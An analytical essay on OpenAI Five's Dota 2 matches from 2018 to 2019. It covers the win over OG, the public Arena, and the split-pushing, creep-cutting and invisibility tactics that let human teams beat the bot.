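gwern reported a suspicion that Five did not grasp how bad it was to lose its barracks. The published rewards make that less likely. Barracks were worth 6 points each, more than any other building, and the team that destroyed them all earned another 4. Nor was Five trained only for immediate gains, since OpenAI had set future rewards to lose half their value over 14 minutes. Either Five had not learned to act on these incentives in unfamiliar situations, or it had learned to and made mistakes in the fights that mattered. The games don't separate the two. Julian Togelius, an AI researcher, raised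 a related difficulty on Twitter when he asked how anyone could distinguish long-term strategy from behaviour that only looks like it.

Commentators on the broadcast suggested another reason why Five struggled once it fell behind. They thought it would not take the risks needed for a comeback because it preferred a small but likely win to a large but uncertain one. The Verge's analysis treats this as a guess, and it is a fairly weak one. A system rewarded only for winning would have good reason to gamble when losing, because a narrow defeat would be no better than a heavy one. Five was also rewarded for staying alive and keeping its buildings, which could have made it cautious, but that is a different explanation from the one the commentators gave.

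Whatever the cause, the humans needed only ordinary Dota 2 tactics, such as taking towers while the enemy is occupied and building up one strong hero. Cook observed that players who get many games against OpenAI's systems tend to find ways to beat them, but each team in Vancouver played Five only once. At most, the Chinese players could learn from watching Five lose the day before.

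## The 2019 match in which unusual play failed against OpenAI Five

Five next played professionals in public on 13 April 2019 in San Francisco, against OG, the team that had won the championship at which Five lost both of its games. In his opening speech, *OpenAI Five Finals Intro*, Brockman called OG "on another level" compared with Five's earlier opponents. OG had struggled since winning the title, however. The blogger Alex Irpan noted that GosuGamers' ratings placed it only 11th in the world, though he doubted that this mattered much.

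The rules were close to those at The International, except that the teams drafted their own heroes from a pool of 17. Five also had nearly eight months to adapt to one courier per team, compared with a few days before The International. Five won the first game in 38:18 and the second in 20:51.

### OG's plan for the first game

OG picked Earthshaker first, and Five's estimate of its chance of winning rose from 52.8 to 65.1 percent. Five played Earthshaker badly, so the estimate probably undervalued him when played by a professional. OG's fourth pick was Riki, a hero who can stay invisible until he attacks. Berner and colleagues write that Five plays Riki very differently from humans, but its draft program still rated him the best choice OG had left.

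OG chose its line-up to exploit weaknesses it saw in Five. WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity* reports that OG thought Five was weak against early ganks, which are surprise attacks on isolated heroes, and against unpredictable play. Topias "Topson" Taavitsainen played Riki in the middle lane, an unorthodox choice, and Sébastien "Ceb" Debs used Viper for creep cutting.

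Both ideas were reasonable, because Five had handled invisibility badly at the Benchmark and its group attacks on towers worked much less well without creeps. But it isn't clear how much OG had prepared. A commenter in the Reddit thread where gwern followed the game thought the players weren't taking the match seriously, since they kept chatting with Five as they played. He added that professionals had little reason to practise a 17-hero version of Dota 2 that offered no prize money.

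### How Five won from an even position

Five got the first kill within ten seconds, according to The Register's *OpenAI retires its Dota-2 playing bots after crushing e-sport pros*. A few minutes later it posted in the game's chat that its estimated chance of winning was 80 percent. OG's best moment of the early game came at about five minutes, when it killed three of Five's heroes in close succession and Five's estimate fell sharply.

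Five responded to early deaths by buying its heroes back immediately. Human players rarely do this so early, because the gold would otherwise pay for items. Player.One credits the buybacks with turning the game around and quotes Brockman, who wrote that in test games "the bots buy back, the humans laugh, and then the humans lose". However, Synced's *Humans Call GG! OpenAI Five Bots Beat Top Pros OG* (2019) reports that Five still chose bad times to buy back. The buybacks may have limited the damage, but they didn't settle the game, which was still close after 18 minutes.

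At that point OG led 19 kills to 16. OG had just killed Five's Sven and destroyed the first tower in the top lane, and the players asked Five in the chat for a new estimate. Within a minute, Five killed three of OG's heroes in a row, gathered its team in the middle lane and put its chance of winning above 95 percent. The Game Haus's *OpenAI Five vs OG* (2019) describes the commentators as baffled by the number because the game had been so even. Less than two minutes later, Five had destroyed OG's second and third towers in the middle lane and both barracks behind them. It won another important fight at 32 minutes and won the game six minutes later.

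In LiquidDota's *Jerax Interviewed after playing OpenAI*, OG's Jesse "JerAx" Vainikka gave a good reason to distrust Five's 95 percent estimate, saying that it assumed an opponent who played like Five and that OG's real chances were significantly higher. His teammate Johan "N0tail" Sundstein told The Register that he had thought OG would win the first game.

The plan stopped working when Five started looking for large fights, which WIN.gg says it consistently won. Invisibility helps Riki catch a hero who is alone, but it helps him less when five enemies arrive together at a tower, because he has to attack to defend it and attacking reveals him. Creep cutting has a similar drawback, because a hero killing creeps behind the enemy misses any fight that starts elsewhere.

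Five was also well suited to these fights. In one, its Crystal Maiden was surrounded and had less than a tenth of her health left. A human player would probably have tried to escape, but she cast her most powerful spell as her teammates arrived, and Five killed three heroes and lost one. Berner and colleagues list well-judged attacks like this by badly hurt heroes among the main differences between Five's play and human play.

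Five also spread its gold more evenly than OG. By the end of the game, its richest hero was worth about 7,000 gold more than its poorest, while the gap on OG's team was over 18,000. JerAx thought this made Five hard to stop, because all its heroes had useful items by the time they attacked together, so disabling one was not enough. That would also have made OG's ganks less valuable, since no single hero accounted for most of Five's strength.

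JerAx regretted some of OG's decisions. He said the players had at times been too confident that they could outplay Five in a fight it was ready for, and that against a stronger human team they would have split-pushed and given up some towers. OG picked unusual heroes and put one in an unusual lane, but it still took the large fights that Five was best at. Its defeat is therefore weak evidence of how Five would have done against a team that refused to fight.

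### The second game

OG drafted better in the second game by Five's own estimate. Five's estimated chance of winning was about 60 percent, down from roughly 70 percent in the first game, according to gwern. OG had Sniper, one of the heroes Five valued most, along with Earthshaker, Death Prophet, Lion and Slark, but still lost much faster. Five began destroying barracks at 17 minutes, and a minute later it led by 25,000 gold and 31 kills, which Synced calls a gap rarely seen in professional games. Synced and WIN.gg both write that OG surrendered, although Berner and colleagues do not mark the game as a surrender.

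WIN.gg suggests that untested tactics may partly explain OG's first loss but not its second. The first game, in which OG used an odd line-up, was the closer of the two. This is too little evidence to show that the line-up helped, but it makes the line-up hard to blame for the defeat.

After the match, N0tail said that OG would win at least one game out of five, and he thought it would win very reliably with 50 games. OG didn't get to play that many because OpenAI then retired Five from competition. Irpan reports that N0tail also suspected a flaw in how Five dealt with vision, and a team in the Arena later used invisibility successfully.

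### Twelve wins in a row

OpenAI also revealed that day that Five had beaten three professional teams in private since The International. Irpan and gwern report each series as 2-0. Berner and colleagues give a fuller record of 3-0 against Team Lithium, 4-0 against SG Esports and 3-0 against Alliance. The scores may differ because OpenAI at first left out games played under special conditions.

| Date | Opponent | Line-ups | Length of each win |
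|---|---|---|---|
| 5 October 2018 | Team Lithium | Preset, from The International | 48:57, 48:16 |
| 5 October 2018 | Team Lithium | Drafted | 31:33 |
| 16 January 2019 | SG Esports | Preset, from The International | 24:29 (surrender) |
| 16 January 2019 | SG Esports | Drafted | 25:08 (surrender) |
| 16 January 2019 | SG Esports | Same heroes for both teams | 27:36, 25:30 (surrenders) |
| 1 February 2019 | Alliance | Drafted | 17:11, 31:33 |
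| 1 February 2019 | Alliance | "Reverse drafted" | 28:16 |
| 13 April 2019 | OG | Drafted | 38:18, 20:51 |

The recorded game lengths may contain a copying error. Three games are listed at 31:33, one against Lithium, one against Alliance and one against an audience team in June 2018, which would be a strange coincidence. The two long Lithium games do not have this problem.

Those two games came closest to repeating the August matches. Five played with the line-ups from The International, on the same major version of Dota 2 and only six weeks later, and won. The comparison isn't exact because Lithium was a different opponent, and a weaker one if OG really was much stronger. Still, the line-ups alone can't explain why Five lost in Vancouver.

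### What OpenAI had changed

OpenAI attributed the improvement mainly to using eight times as much training compute. Five had played the equivalent of about 10,000 years of Dota 2 by The International and about 45,000 by the OG match. The later version of Five won 99.9 percent of its games against the earlier one. OpenAI cautions that this figure favours the later version because the games used the current version of Dota 2, while the earlier network had trained on an older one.

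Besides the extra compute, the 2019 version had more than three times as many parameters as the August version, and OpenAI had kept adding to what the network could observe and do. In October it gave Five information about when Roshan would reappear, and in November better data on enemy heroes who had gone out of sight. In January it improved the inputs for spells that affect an area. The team used a method it called surgery to keep the trained network through each change. When it added a new input, for example, it set the new connections to zero, so the network at first played exactly as before and then gradually learned to use the input.

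Giving Five control of buyback in December was harder. At first the network used buyback worse than the old script had. Since both sides in self-play misused it, Five began to adapt its overall strategy to games full of bad buybacks, which would have lowered its skill. The team solved this by giving the network control in a small share of training games and slowly raising that share to 100 percent.

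A later experiment suggests that OpenAI gave too much credit to compute alone. In May 2019 the team began training a new network, Rerun, from scratch with the final game version, inputs and network size. After about 150 petaflop/s-days of training, Rerun won over 98 percent of its games against the final Five, which had used about 770 by the OG match. By OpenAI's eightfold figure, the version at The International had used roughly 100, so Rerun became far stronger than that version with only about 50 percent more compute. More training clearly helped Five, but much of it went into training a smaller network and adapting to changes along the way.

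Critics in 2018 had blamed Five's losses on poor long-term planning, so the time over which it valued future rewards matters too. Berner and colleagues measure it with a horizon, $H$:

$$H = \frac{T}{1-\gamma}$$

Here $T$ is the 0.133 seconds between decisions, and $\gamma$ is the factor that multiplies a future reward once for each decision until it arrives. The closer $\gamma$ is to 1, the more a distant reward counts. The team took a skilled agent trained with a horizon of 180 seconds and continued its training with longer horizons. It won more often as the horizon grew, up to the longest they tried, 6 to 12 minutes, so the method could learn from consequences that far away.

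Over the project, Five's horizon rose from 60 seconds to 14 minutes. But OpenAI was already describing rewards on a 14-minute scale in August 2018, so a longer horizon probably doesn't explain why Five did better afterwards. Rerun, which had a horizon of only 6 minutes, also surpassed Five.

OpenAI tried to widen the hero pool by training with up to 25 heroes for several weeks, but the new heroes reached only about 5,000 MMR (matchmaking rating, the game's measure of skill), around the 95th percentile of players. That was too weak for a professional match, so the team went back to the old pool and removed Lich, whose abilities had changed. One commenter in gwern's thread argued that the remaining 17 lacked the highly mobile heroes that human teams use to split-push against an early group attack. If so, OG had fewer good ways to carry out the strategy JerAx wished it had used.

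### A better late game, or fewer late games?

On the day of the match, gwern asked whether Five had fixed its long-term strategy or had just become so strong early in the game that OG never had a chance to stall and build up, as the teams in Vancouver had done. He thought no one could tell from the match, because Five never fell far behind.

The long Lithium games are the best evidence that Five's weakness in long games had been fixed. In August 2018, Five lost all five of its games that lasted more than 35 minutes. In October, it won two that lasted over 48 minutes. It could therefore beat professionals in long games, at least sometimes, before most of the extra training. However, Five may have been ahead for most of both games and slow to finish, so their length doesn't show whether it ever had to recover from a large deficit.

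People who watched or played Five also noticed that it no longer played every situation as if it were ahead. According to Berner and colleagues, later versions avoided fights and gathered gold when they were behind. JerAx also thought Five understood the middle of the game and judged risk better than before, but he said it was "willing to do more" when it was behind, which sounds bolder than avoiding fights.

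There is also good evidence that opponents reached the late game less often. After October, only one of Five's nine games against professionals lasted more than 32 minutes, though that figure is less impressive than it looks because SG Esports surrendered all four of its games. JerAx thought Five was strongest between minutes 5 and 15, and that OG would have had a very good chance if it had got past 20 minutes on even terms. In the first game, OG came within about two minutes of doing so.

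Both explanations are probably partly right. Five had learned to win long games, and it had also become so strong early in games that it seldom needed to. In the Arena, which opened five days after the OG match, Five lost 42 games. The team that beat it most often did so by split-pushing and refusing the large fights that OG had accepted. That approach should not have kept working if Five had learned to handle long games in general. More likely, it had learned to handle them against opponents who were still willing to fight it.

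## The first public teams to win in the Arena

OpenAI opened Five to the public on the evening of Thursday 18 April 2019. In GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*, Jonathan Raiman said that many of his colleagues felt both anticipation and fear. They had spent months preparing Five for professional teams, and now anyone on the internet could search it for blind spots. The public had quickly found several blind spots in OpenAI's previous Dota 2 bot.

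### The bot of 2017

That bot, which appeared at The International in August 2017, played one against one. According to PC Gamer's *Elon Musk heralds the future of AI*, it could play only games in which both sides used the hero Shadow Fiend. A player wins such a game by killing the opposing hero twice or destroying a tower.

According to OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017), the bot beat the professional Arteezy 10-0, the former world champion Dendi 2-0, and Sumail, the top one-against-one player at the time, 6-0. Several earlier opponents had predicted that Sumail would find a way to beat it. He won two of three games against the previous day's version but called the current one unbeatable.

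OpenAI also let visitors to the tournament play the bot. They played more than 1,000 games, trying to win by any means possible, and found several ways to do it.

One trick was creep pulling. The player walked deep into the bot's territory, to where its creeps appeared, and provoked them into giving chase. The player repeated this with each new group and ended up leading dozens of creeps around the map. Without their support, the bot's tower eventually fell. Like creep cutting, the trick deprived the bot of its creeps and gave it few chances to use its precision in a fight.

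Another trick needed only two items, an orb of venom and a wind lace. The orb slows an enemy and the lace speeds up its owner, so the player could catch the bot and kill it at the start of the game. A second kill won the game. Some players rated between 6,000 and 7,000 MMR killed the bot early without these items, by hitting it with three to five of Shadow Fiend's attack spells in a short time. That took a lot of skill, so it is closer to good play than to an exploit.

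Pajkatt, a professional, had already won a game by surprising the bot with an unusually early magic wand, an item that heals its owner. He lured the bot into a fight and used the wand to heal himself during it. OpenAI wrote that the bot was generally very good at judging who would win a fight, but it had never played against someone with an early wand. It had trained with a few dozen sets of items that the team had approved, none of which included this purchase, and the team then added it.

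OpenAI thought similar additions would fix the visitors' tricks in the one-against-one game. It did not think this would work for five against five, which would need a system able to handle "totally weird and wacky situations it's never seen".

Five's victory over OG did not show whether it was safe from tricks, just as the earlier bot's victory over Sumail had not shown that it was. Berner and colleagues write that a win over the world champions indicates great skill but doesn't prove a broad understanding of what the human community can come up with. They ran the Arena to see whether creative or unfamiliar play could beat Five consistently. In Vice's *We Will Win*, Brockman also asked whether people would find exploits that let even low-ranked teams win.

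### The rules of the Arena

Players signed up through Steam, the platform that runs Dota 2, and chose a competitive or cooperative mode (Rappler, 2019). In competitive games, five people played against Five, and only these games tested whether people could beat it. In cooperative games, people and copies of Five shared a team. OpenAI had not trained the system to play with humans and was surprised at how well this worked.

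The Arena was due to close just before midnight on Sunday 21 April. OpenAI couldn't easily keep it open longer, because Five needed more training for every new version of Dota 2. According to nadipity, the team hoped that Valve, the game's developer, would not release a new version that weekend.

Both sides chose from the same 17 heroes as in the OG match, and the items that let a player control extra units were still unavailable. Player.One adds that teams could not ban heroes, whereas in an ordinary competitive draft each team bans some so that nobody can pick them. Without bans, a team that found a successful line-up could use it again, unless Five picked one of the heroes first.

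The network did not learn during the event. David Farhi of OpenAI explained in nadipity's thread that the team had exported a frozen copy a few days earlier. Training continued elsewhere, but the team did not expect to install a newer copy, because the improvement would be too small to justify the technical risk. Adding the Arena games to the training data would have made almost no difference, because when Farhi wrote, they amounted to less play than Five generated in about a minute of training.

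Challengers therefore faced an opponent that did not change all weekend. As WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* points out, teams could repeat whatever had worked for them. They could also copy each other, and the public leaderboard showed who had won.

### Alpha Red and Wagamama

According to GamesBeat, the first human victory came after 459 games, six hours and nine minutes into the event. The winner was Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand. It was just after midnight in California and early afternoon in Thailand. Vice and ONE Esports report that the game took about 45 minutes and Alpha Red had 34 kills to Five's 24.

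Neither outlet describes Alpha Red's heroes or tactics. The game's length fits the pattern of 2018, when all of Five's losses to strong teams took more than 35 minutes. Alpha Red's large lead in kills is more surprising, because paiN Gaming had beaten Five despite getting fewer kills, by taking towers while Five was busy. Alpha Red evidently did more than run away from fights, but it may have caught Five's heroes alone, so the score doesn't show that it won the large group fights in which Five was strongest.

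More wins followed within hours, and one looked suspicious. The leaderboard listed a single player who had apparently won in only seven minutes. Five did not surrender, so a real win would have required destroying a whole lane of towers, the two towers beside the Ancient and the Ancient itself in that time. Vice reported that the game was under investigation. ONE Esports mentions allegations of cheating by human players but does not say which game they concerned. Player.One's summary of the final results lists the shortest human win as 26 minutes and 32 seconds, so OpenAI apparently did not count the seven-minute game.

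The Swedish player Niklas "Wagamama" Högström also won early in the event. Vice quotes a transcript from Reddit in which he encouraged other players: "They are not learning, but we humans are. We will win." People who studied his game concluded that Five never tried to deny towers and was bad at split-pushing. Vice cautions that both conclusions came from one team's experience.

### What players told each other

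Players collected findings like these in Reddit threads and on Discord. ONE Esports reports that some threads and servers were devoted entirely to beating Five. OpenAI staff were also answering questions on Reddit at the time, and some of their answers would have been useful to challengers. For example, they confirmed that Five's consumable items came from a script and that its input data had gaps.

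Pooling their findings let teams learn from games they had not played. WIN.gg counted three winning teams in the first 1,000 games, while Vice counted nine after a little over 1,900, including the disputed one. By these counts, wins became more frequent as the findings spread, but the numbers are so small that the arrival of a few stronger teams could also explain the change.

When a tower's health is very low, its own team can destroy it, or "deny" it, so that the attackers get less gold. Wagamama's game suggested that Five never did this. That made Five's towers slightly more valuable to its opponents, but only if they could get a tower's health that low.

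**Split-pushing.** Vice's wording leaves it unclear whether Five was bad at split-pushing or at defending against it. A player in nadipity's thread meant the second, since he listed split-pushing among the weaknesses opponents could exploit. That weakness was potentially far more serious than the missed denials, because it could lose Five the game. Another player asked whether Five could learn to win without attacking with all five heroes together. FakePsyho, an OpenAI engineer, replied that Five's strategies were more varied than that, and that its coordination made a group attack much more dangerous than the same attack by humans. He did not say how Five defended when its opponents stayed apart.

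Players reported that Five's heroes still walked into Sniper's shrapnel and left only after taking damage. A commenter called RogueCarpet said the networks could not detect where the spell was, and that they detected Earthshaker's wall of rock only when it forced a hero to take an unexpected path.

The explanation is puzzling for Shrapnel, because OpenAI had written in June 2018 that Five lacked this information only "until recently". RogueCarpet may have been repeating an old explanation, or the data may still have been incomplete. suchenzang, from OpenAI, agreed with his comment and said engineers inevitably forget some observations, but she did not mention Shrapnel. The players could still be right about what Five did, even if the explanation was out of date. To exploit the weakness, a team also had to get Sniper in the draft, where Five valued him highly.

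When a player asked OpenAI's staff about Five's habit of stacking wards in one spot, FakePsyho called the warding a mystery and was fairly sure it had been better at the Benchmark, eight months earlier. Bad wards made it easier for opponents to move around unseen.

The same player asked why Five left single monsters alive in the camps between the lanes, where heroes go to earn extra gold. A camp refills only when it is empty, so one survivor can stop a new group from appearing. nadipity said it was unclear whether Five understood these rules, and even less clear whether it understood the timing.

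A viewer called Wivyx, who had watched several human victories, thought that Five reacted to what it saw but didn't anticipate the moves of hidden enemies. Human players suspect an ambush when all the enemy heroes vanish from the map, and they set a trap for an opponent who keeps returning to the top lane to attack buildings, but Wivyx saw Five do neither.

suchenzang answered that Five's reasoning was hard to compare with a person's. She pointed to the first OG game, in which Five had predicted victory while the game still looked even. That is evidence that it could judge its overall chances, which is a different skill from guessing where a hidden opponent will appear. Raiman offered better evidence of planning. The team had trained Five to make some extra predictions about its own play, and these suggested that it committed to particular towers and other targets 60 to 90 seconds ahead.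 But this concerned Five's own plans, while Wivyx had complained about its response to other people's.

OpenAI's staff reported that Five won about 5 percent more often from the Radiant corner of the map than from the opposite corner, Dire. Test teams had noticed that when Five played as Dire, it put too much effort into taking one of Radiant's outer towers. According to Player.One, 27 of the 42 human wins came from teams playing as Radiant, which put Five on its weaker side. However, human teams also win more often as Radiant against each other, because the map favours that side.

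Nobody had measured how much most of these weaknesses mattered, and some might not have been weaknesses at all. FakePsyho said Five had trouble learning to destroy the melee barracks before the ranged ones, as good players do, but he allowed for a small chance that Five was right.

### Never take a fair fight

Brockman gave Vice the clearest summary of how people were winning. He said they work together, use every weakness they can find, gradually build up their resources and, "most importantly, never engage Five in a fair fight". He was speaking after only a handful of wins, but his advice fits how the Chinese players had won in Vancouver and how OG had lost in San Francisco.

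A team avoiding a fair fight could still send three heroes to attack one of Five's when he was alone, then leave before the other four arrived. Alpha Red's lead in kills is consistent with this approach, although nobody has shown that it played that way. Waiting was probably harder than ambushing, because Five was most dangerous early on and a team that wanted to build up slowly had to give ground without losing its base.

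Brockman told Vice that some of the weaknesses came from the parts of Five that were scripted. In a tweet quoted by ONE Esports, he called the scripts a clear weakness that more training would not change, but said Five could still learn to deal with things like invisibility. The network was frozen that weekend, so challengers could keep exploiting even the weaknesses that more training could have fixed.

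Winning in the Arena was harder than buying two items and chasing Shadow Fiend. After the event, Brockman told GamesBeat that nobody had found the kind of simple exploit that works against hand-programmed bots. Knowing Five's weaknesses also did not guarantee a second win. When Brockman spoke to Vice during the event, no team had yet beaten Five twice in a row.

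## The team that won ten games by split-pushing

One team beat Five ten times in a row in the Arena, almost a quarter of Five's losses there. The most detailed press account of its method, by ONE Esports, is two paragraphs long. The team avoided large fights, attacked buildings in a single lane, and stopped Five's creeps from reaching the team's base. It used invisibility to escape and bought items that damage buildings so it could destroy the Ancient quickly.

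ONE Esports gives no source for its account and doesn't say who the players were, which heroes they played or how long any of the ten games lasted. GamesBeat and Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) mention the team but don't describe how it played. Going by Player.One's figure for the shortest human win, the ten games together took at least four hours and 25 minutes. In nadipity's Reddit thread, which gwern archived, Raiman wrote that OpenAI planned to publish the replay files and an analysis of the results and heroes after the event. Those replays would be the best check on ONE Esports' account.

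ONE Esports' account fits what players and Brockman had said about split-pushing and invisibility. But the site also wrote about the online threads where players shared such findings, so it may have taken parts of its account from those threads.

### Refusing the large fights

Five was most dangerous when all ten heroes met in one place, so the team avoided that. When opponents won't fight, a strong human team usually spreads out to collect gold across most of the map, places wards to find the missing heroes, and catches them one at a time. The Wire wrote that a team has to split up to keep an advantage because the map takes so long to cross, and that the heroes in the 2018 version of Five seemed reluctant to do so.

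That reluctance may have faded by 2019. Berner and colleagues write that the final version moved its heroes back and forth across the map much more often than human players do. But it still relied on large group battles, which opponents can avoid by staying apart.

A team that refuses to fight early in the game will probably lose its first-tier towers, because they have no backdoor protection and nobody is there to defend them. According to JerAx, Five was also at its strongest then, before most heroes can afford the items this method needs. The team got through that stage ten times in a row, but ONE Esports doesn't explain how.

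### Attacking the lane that Five had left

Once Five had gathered in one place, the team attacked buildings elsewhere. Players call this "ratting", and good teams can counter it in several ways. They can keep one hero nearby who kills creeps quickly, or hide two heroes beside the next tower and wait for the attacker. If they are far enough ahead, they can ignore him and finish the game.

The viewer Wivyx hadn't seen Five set such a trap. It's less clear whether Five used the last option well. FakePsyho wrote in nadipity's thread that Five greatly underrated how well its five-hero attacks would work against people, because it had only played against itself. If so, it may have turned back from attacks it should have finished. ONE Esports doesn't report how many heroes Five sent home when it lost a tower, or how quickly they went.

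### Cutting the creeps

How much time the team gained by cutting creeps depended on the strength of backdoor protection. Judging by the Dota 2 Wiki's history of changes, a protected building in the April 2019 Arena took 40 percent less damage and healed 90 health per second. Five played on version 7.21d, and the damage reduction rose to 50 percent only after the game added outposts in version 7.23, which the Dota 2 Wiki's *November 26, 2019 Patch* (2019) dates to seven months after the Arena.

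Suppose a group of heroes deals $D$ damage per second to a tower, after subtracting what the tower's armor blocks. The time $t$ it needs to destroy a protected tower with health $H$ is:

$$t = \frac{H}{0.6D - 90}$$

The formula applies only when $D$ is above 150. At 150 or below, the tower healed at least as fast as the heroes could damage it. A second-tier tower had 1,900 health, so heroes who dealt 200 damage per second needed about 63 seconds to destroy it without creeps and less than 10 seconds with them.

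The defenders have to kill the attackers' lane creeps before they reach the tower. Once a creep has switched off the tower's protection, the protection returns only after 15 seconds with no attacking creep nearby. A single creep that gets through therefore gives the attackers at least 15 seconds at full damage, which in this example is more than enough to destroy the tower.

When a human team reaches a tower and finds no creeps there, it normally looks for whoever is killing them. One hero can chase that opponent away or escort the next wave while the others back off or change lanes. ONE Esports reports only that Five could not get through the tower's protection. Five's heroes may have kept hitting the tower, waited for another wave or gone home, any of which would have given the humans time elsewhere on the map.

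### Using invisibility

According to ONE Esports, the team used invisibility to escape ganks and to attack buildings and then run away. Towers reveal invisible heroes within 700 units, so the team could not have attacked buildings unseen for long. But a hero walks about 300 units per second and can leave that range in two or three seconds. Invisibility mainly let the attacker reach the lane without warning and disappear when defenders arrived.

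Strong players carry dust or sentry wards once they know an opponent can turn invisible, and often assign one hero to use them. Five depended on its scripts to buy these items. ONE Esports writes that Five had "yet to properly figure out" invisibility, which could mean that Five lacked the items, used them at the wrong time, or stopped looking once the hero had vanished.

The team may not have needed a naturally invisible hero, because an item could make almost any hero invisible. Riki, who is naturally invisible, was on OpenAI's hero list for the Benchmark and remained available in the Arena. However, Five could pick him first, and its draft program had rated him highly against OG. The same pool included Queen of Pain, who can jump a short distance out of danger, and Death Prophet, whose ghosts also attack buildings. All three would suit this method, but which heroes the team chose is unknown.

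### One exchange, as an illustration

This example is invented, but the towers' health and the backdoor protection rules are those of version 7.21d. All five of Five's heroes attack the humans' second-tier tower in the middle lane, dealing a total of 200 damage per second. One human is behind them, killing their creeps. Another human and his creeps attack Five's second-tier tower in the top lane, and together they deal 100 damage per second. The other three humans stay out of reach.

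| Time | Middle lane | Top lane |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | Five attacks the human tower without creeps. The tower loses 30 health per second. | The human and his creeps attack Five's tower. It loses 100 health per second. |
| 0:16 | The human tower has 1,420 health left. Three of Five's heroes stop attacking and start to teleport. | Five's tower has 300 health left. |
| 0:19 | Two heroes are still attacking. They deal 80 damage per second, too little to stop the tower from healing. | Five's tower falls just as the first defender arrives. The human turns invisible and leaves. |
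| 0:28 | The human tower is back at full health. | Three of Five's heroes are in a lane with nobody to fight. |

Five loses a tower, gains nothing, and has its heroes split between two lanes. The two in the middle face up to four humans, so the humans can take a fight where they outnumber Five's heroes, without having to beat the whole team.

Reacting faster would have been of limited help to Five, because even if one of its heroes had teleported back at once and killed the human's creeps, the tower would have stayed unprotected for another 15 seconds. The defender would also have had to drive the human off, or already be in the lane when the creeps arrived. To be there in time, Five would have had to guess where a hidden hero was going, which Wivyx thought it did badly.

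Five could also reasonably have stayed in the middle lane. It would have needed 47 more seconds to destroy the human tower, while the human in the top lane went on to the next building, which is a poor trade for Five in this example. But with twice as much damage, Five would have destroyed the protected tower in under 13 seconds. Creep cutting delays a strong attack but can't hold it off indefinitely, so the humans had to use that time to take something.

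### Destroying the Ancient

After enough of these exchanges, Five had lost the towers that guard its Ancient. The team had bought items that help against buildings, though ONE Esports doesn't list them. Buying such items usually leaves a team with fewer items that help in fights. That makes them a bad choice for a team that expects to fight, but it mattered less here because the team planned to avoid fights.

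The Ancient in version 7.21d had 4,500 health and healed 12 per second even without backdoor protection. Heroes who deal 400 damage per second could destroy it in about 12 seconds with creeps nearby, or about 33 seconds without them. The extra damage mattered because defenders can return within 12 seconds if they leave immediately. A teleport takes about three seconds for the first hero and longer for those who follow to the same building.

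A human team also has the Glyph of Fortification, which made all its buildings invulnerable for six seconds in that version. Players save it for this kind of emergency and use the time to teleport home or buy back dead heroes. Most would abandon an attack on a tower as soon as their Ancient began to lose health, since losing the Ancient ends the game.

ONE Esports reports that Five was too slow to protect its Ancient, and attributes this to a failure to recognize the danger. That may be right, since in Vancouver Five had given up parts of its base for Roshan. But Five would also have been too slow if its heroes were dead or had no way to teleport. Without a replay, it is hard to tell how often Five could have saved the Ancient and didn't try.

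### Other teams that won more than once

Press reports differ on how many other teams had winning streaks. Engadget reports that three teams besides the ten-win team won three games in a row. GamesBeat reports that four teams won two in a row and three won three, apparently including the ten-win team in both counts. WIN.gg counts only two teams with streaks between three and ten games.

The totals in Berner and colleagues help to reconcile these reports. Twenty-nine teams won 42 games, which is 13 wins beyond each team's first. The ten-win team had nine of those extra wins, leaving four for everyone else. Engadget's version would require six of these extra wins from the other teams, and GamesBeat's would require five. WIN.gg's two teams fit if GamesBeat is right that four teams won at least twice in a row. In that case, one team won ten games, one won three, two won two each, and the other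 25 won once. This assumes all the reports counted teams the same way.

Some groups may have beaten Five more than once without being recorded as repeat winners. The 29 winning teams had 145 places, but GamesBeat counts only 115 players who beat Five. If that count is complete, some people won with more than one team. A group that replaced one player between wins might then count as two teams, and its second win would not appear as a repeat. Players who won with more than one team would also have taken what they had learned to new teammates.

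No report describes how the other repeat winners played. They might have found the same method, used another, or been good enough to win a few ordinary games. GamesBeat reports that human teams with at least one win won only 24 percent of their games, a figure that presumably includes the ten-win team.

### Whether ordinary players could have copied it

Before the Arena, Irpan (2019) predicted that somebody would find a "cheese" strategy that Five handled badly. Cheese is players' slang for a trick that wins easily against an opponent who doesn't know how to counter it. The ten-win team's split-pushing partly fits that definition, because Five apparently hadn't learned to counter it. Human teams had known about split-pushing for years and had learned how. But the method was not as easy as buying two items and chasing the 2017 bot.

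Parts of the strategy were easy to copy. Anyone could read that Five struggled with invisibility, buy items for attacking buildings, and agree not to fight. Surviving long enough to use these tactics was harder. The attacker in the empty lane had to leave before the defenders reached him, and Five's heroes were very good at killing someone who stayed too long. The player cutting creeps had to catch every wave, since a single missed creep could lead to the loss of a tower. The remaining players had to stay close enough to threaten Five without letting it start a large fight.

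Knowing the general idea was not enough to beat Five. OG's N0tail told The Register that his team just had to split Five's heroes up, yet OG still took fights that suited Five, despite being far better than almost any team in the Arena. Carrying out the plan took discipline as well as skill. The players who beat Five in the Arena were mostly experts, with an average rating of 6,500 MMR.

If ordinary players could have easily copied the method, wins should have become more common late in the event. Around the time of Vice's count, after a little over 1,900 games, no team had yet won twice in a row, so nearly all of the ten-win streak must have come later. Humans had won about 0.42 percent of games by then, excluding the disputed seven-minute game. In the roughly 5,350 games that followed, teams other than the ten-win team won about 0.45 percent.

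That is almost no change, but it is weak evidence about the method. The ten-win team may have finished its streak too late for others to learn from it, and many challengers had probably never read the threads. Some may have tried to split-push and lost before they had the items to do it. The public did not start beating Five regularly that weekend, but ordinary players would have had much more time to practice if Five had stayed online, unchanged, for months.

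## What the losses had in common and what caused them

OpenAI Five lost with heroes it drafted itself, heroes a third party picked, and heroes an audience picked to make it lose. It lost both when each hero had a courier and when the team shared one, and with both the small network of 2018 and the large one of 2019. The table compares the best-documented losses.

| Opponent | Who chose Five's heroes | Length | How the humans won | Kind of loss |
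|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark team | The audience | 35:47 | They faced heroes who were weak early and badly matched | Bad line-up |
| Team Secret, two games | Five | 48:46 and 38:55 | Unknown, but after adjusting to Five's style | Probably better play |
| paiN Gaming | A third party | 52:29 | They took towers while Five was busy with Roshan | Better play |
| Chinese stars | A third party | 45:44 | They built up one hero while four others kept Five occupied | Better play |
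| Alpha Red | Five | About 45 minutes | Unknown, with a 34–24 lead in kills | Unclear |
| The ten-win team | Five | At least 26:32 each | They split-pushed, cut creeps and used invisibility | Exploit |

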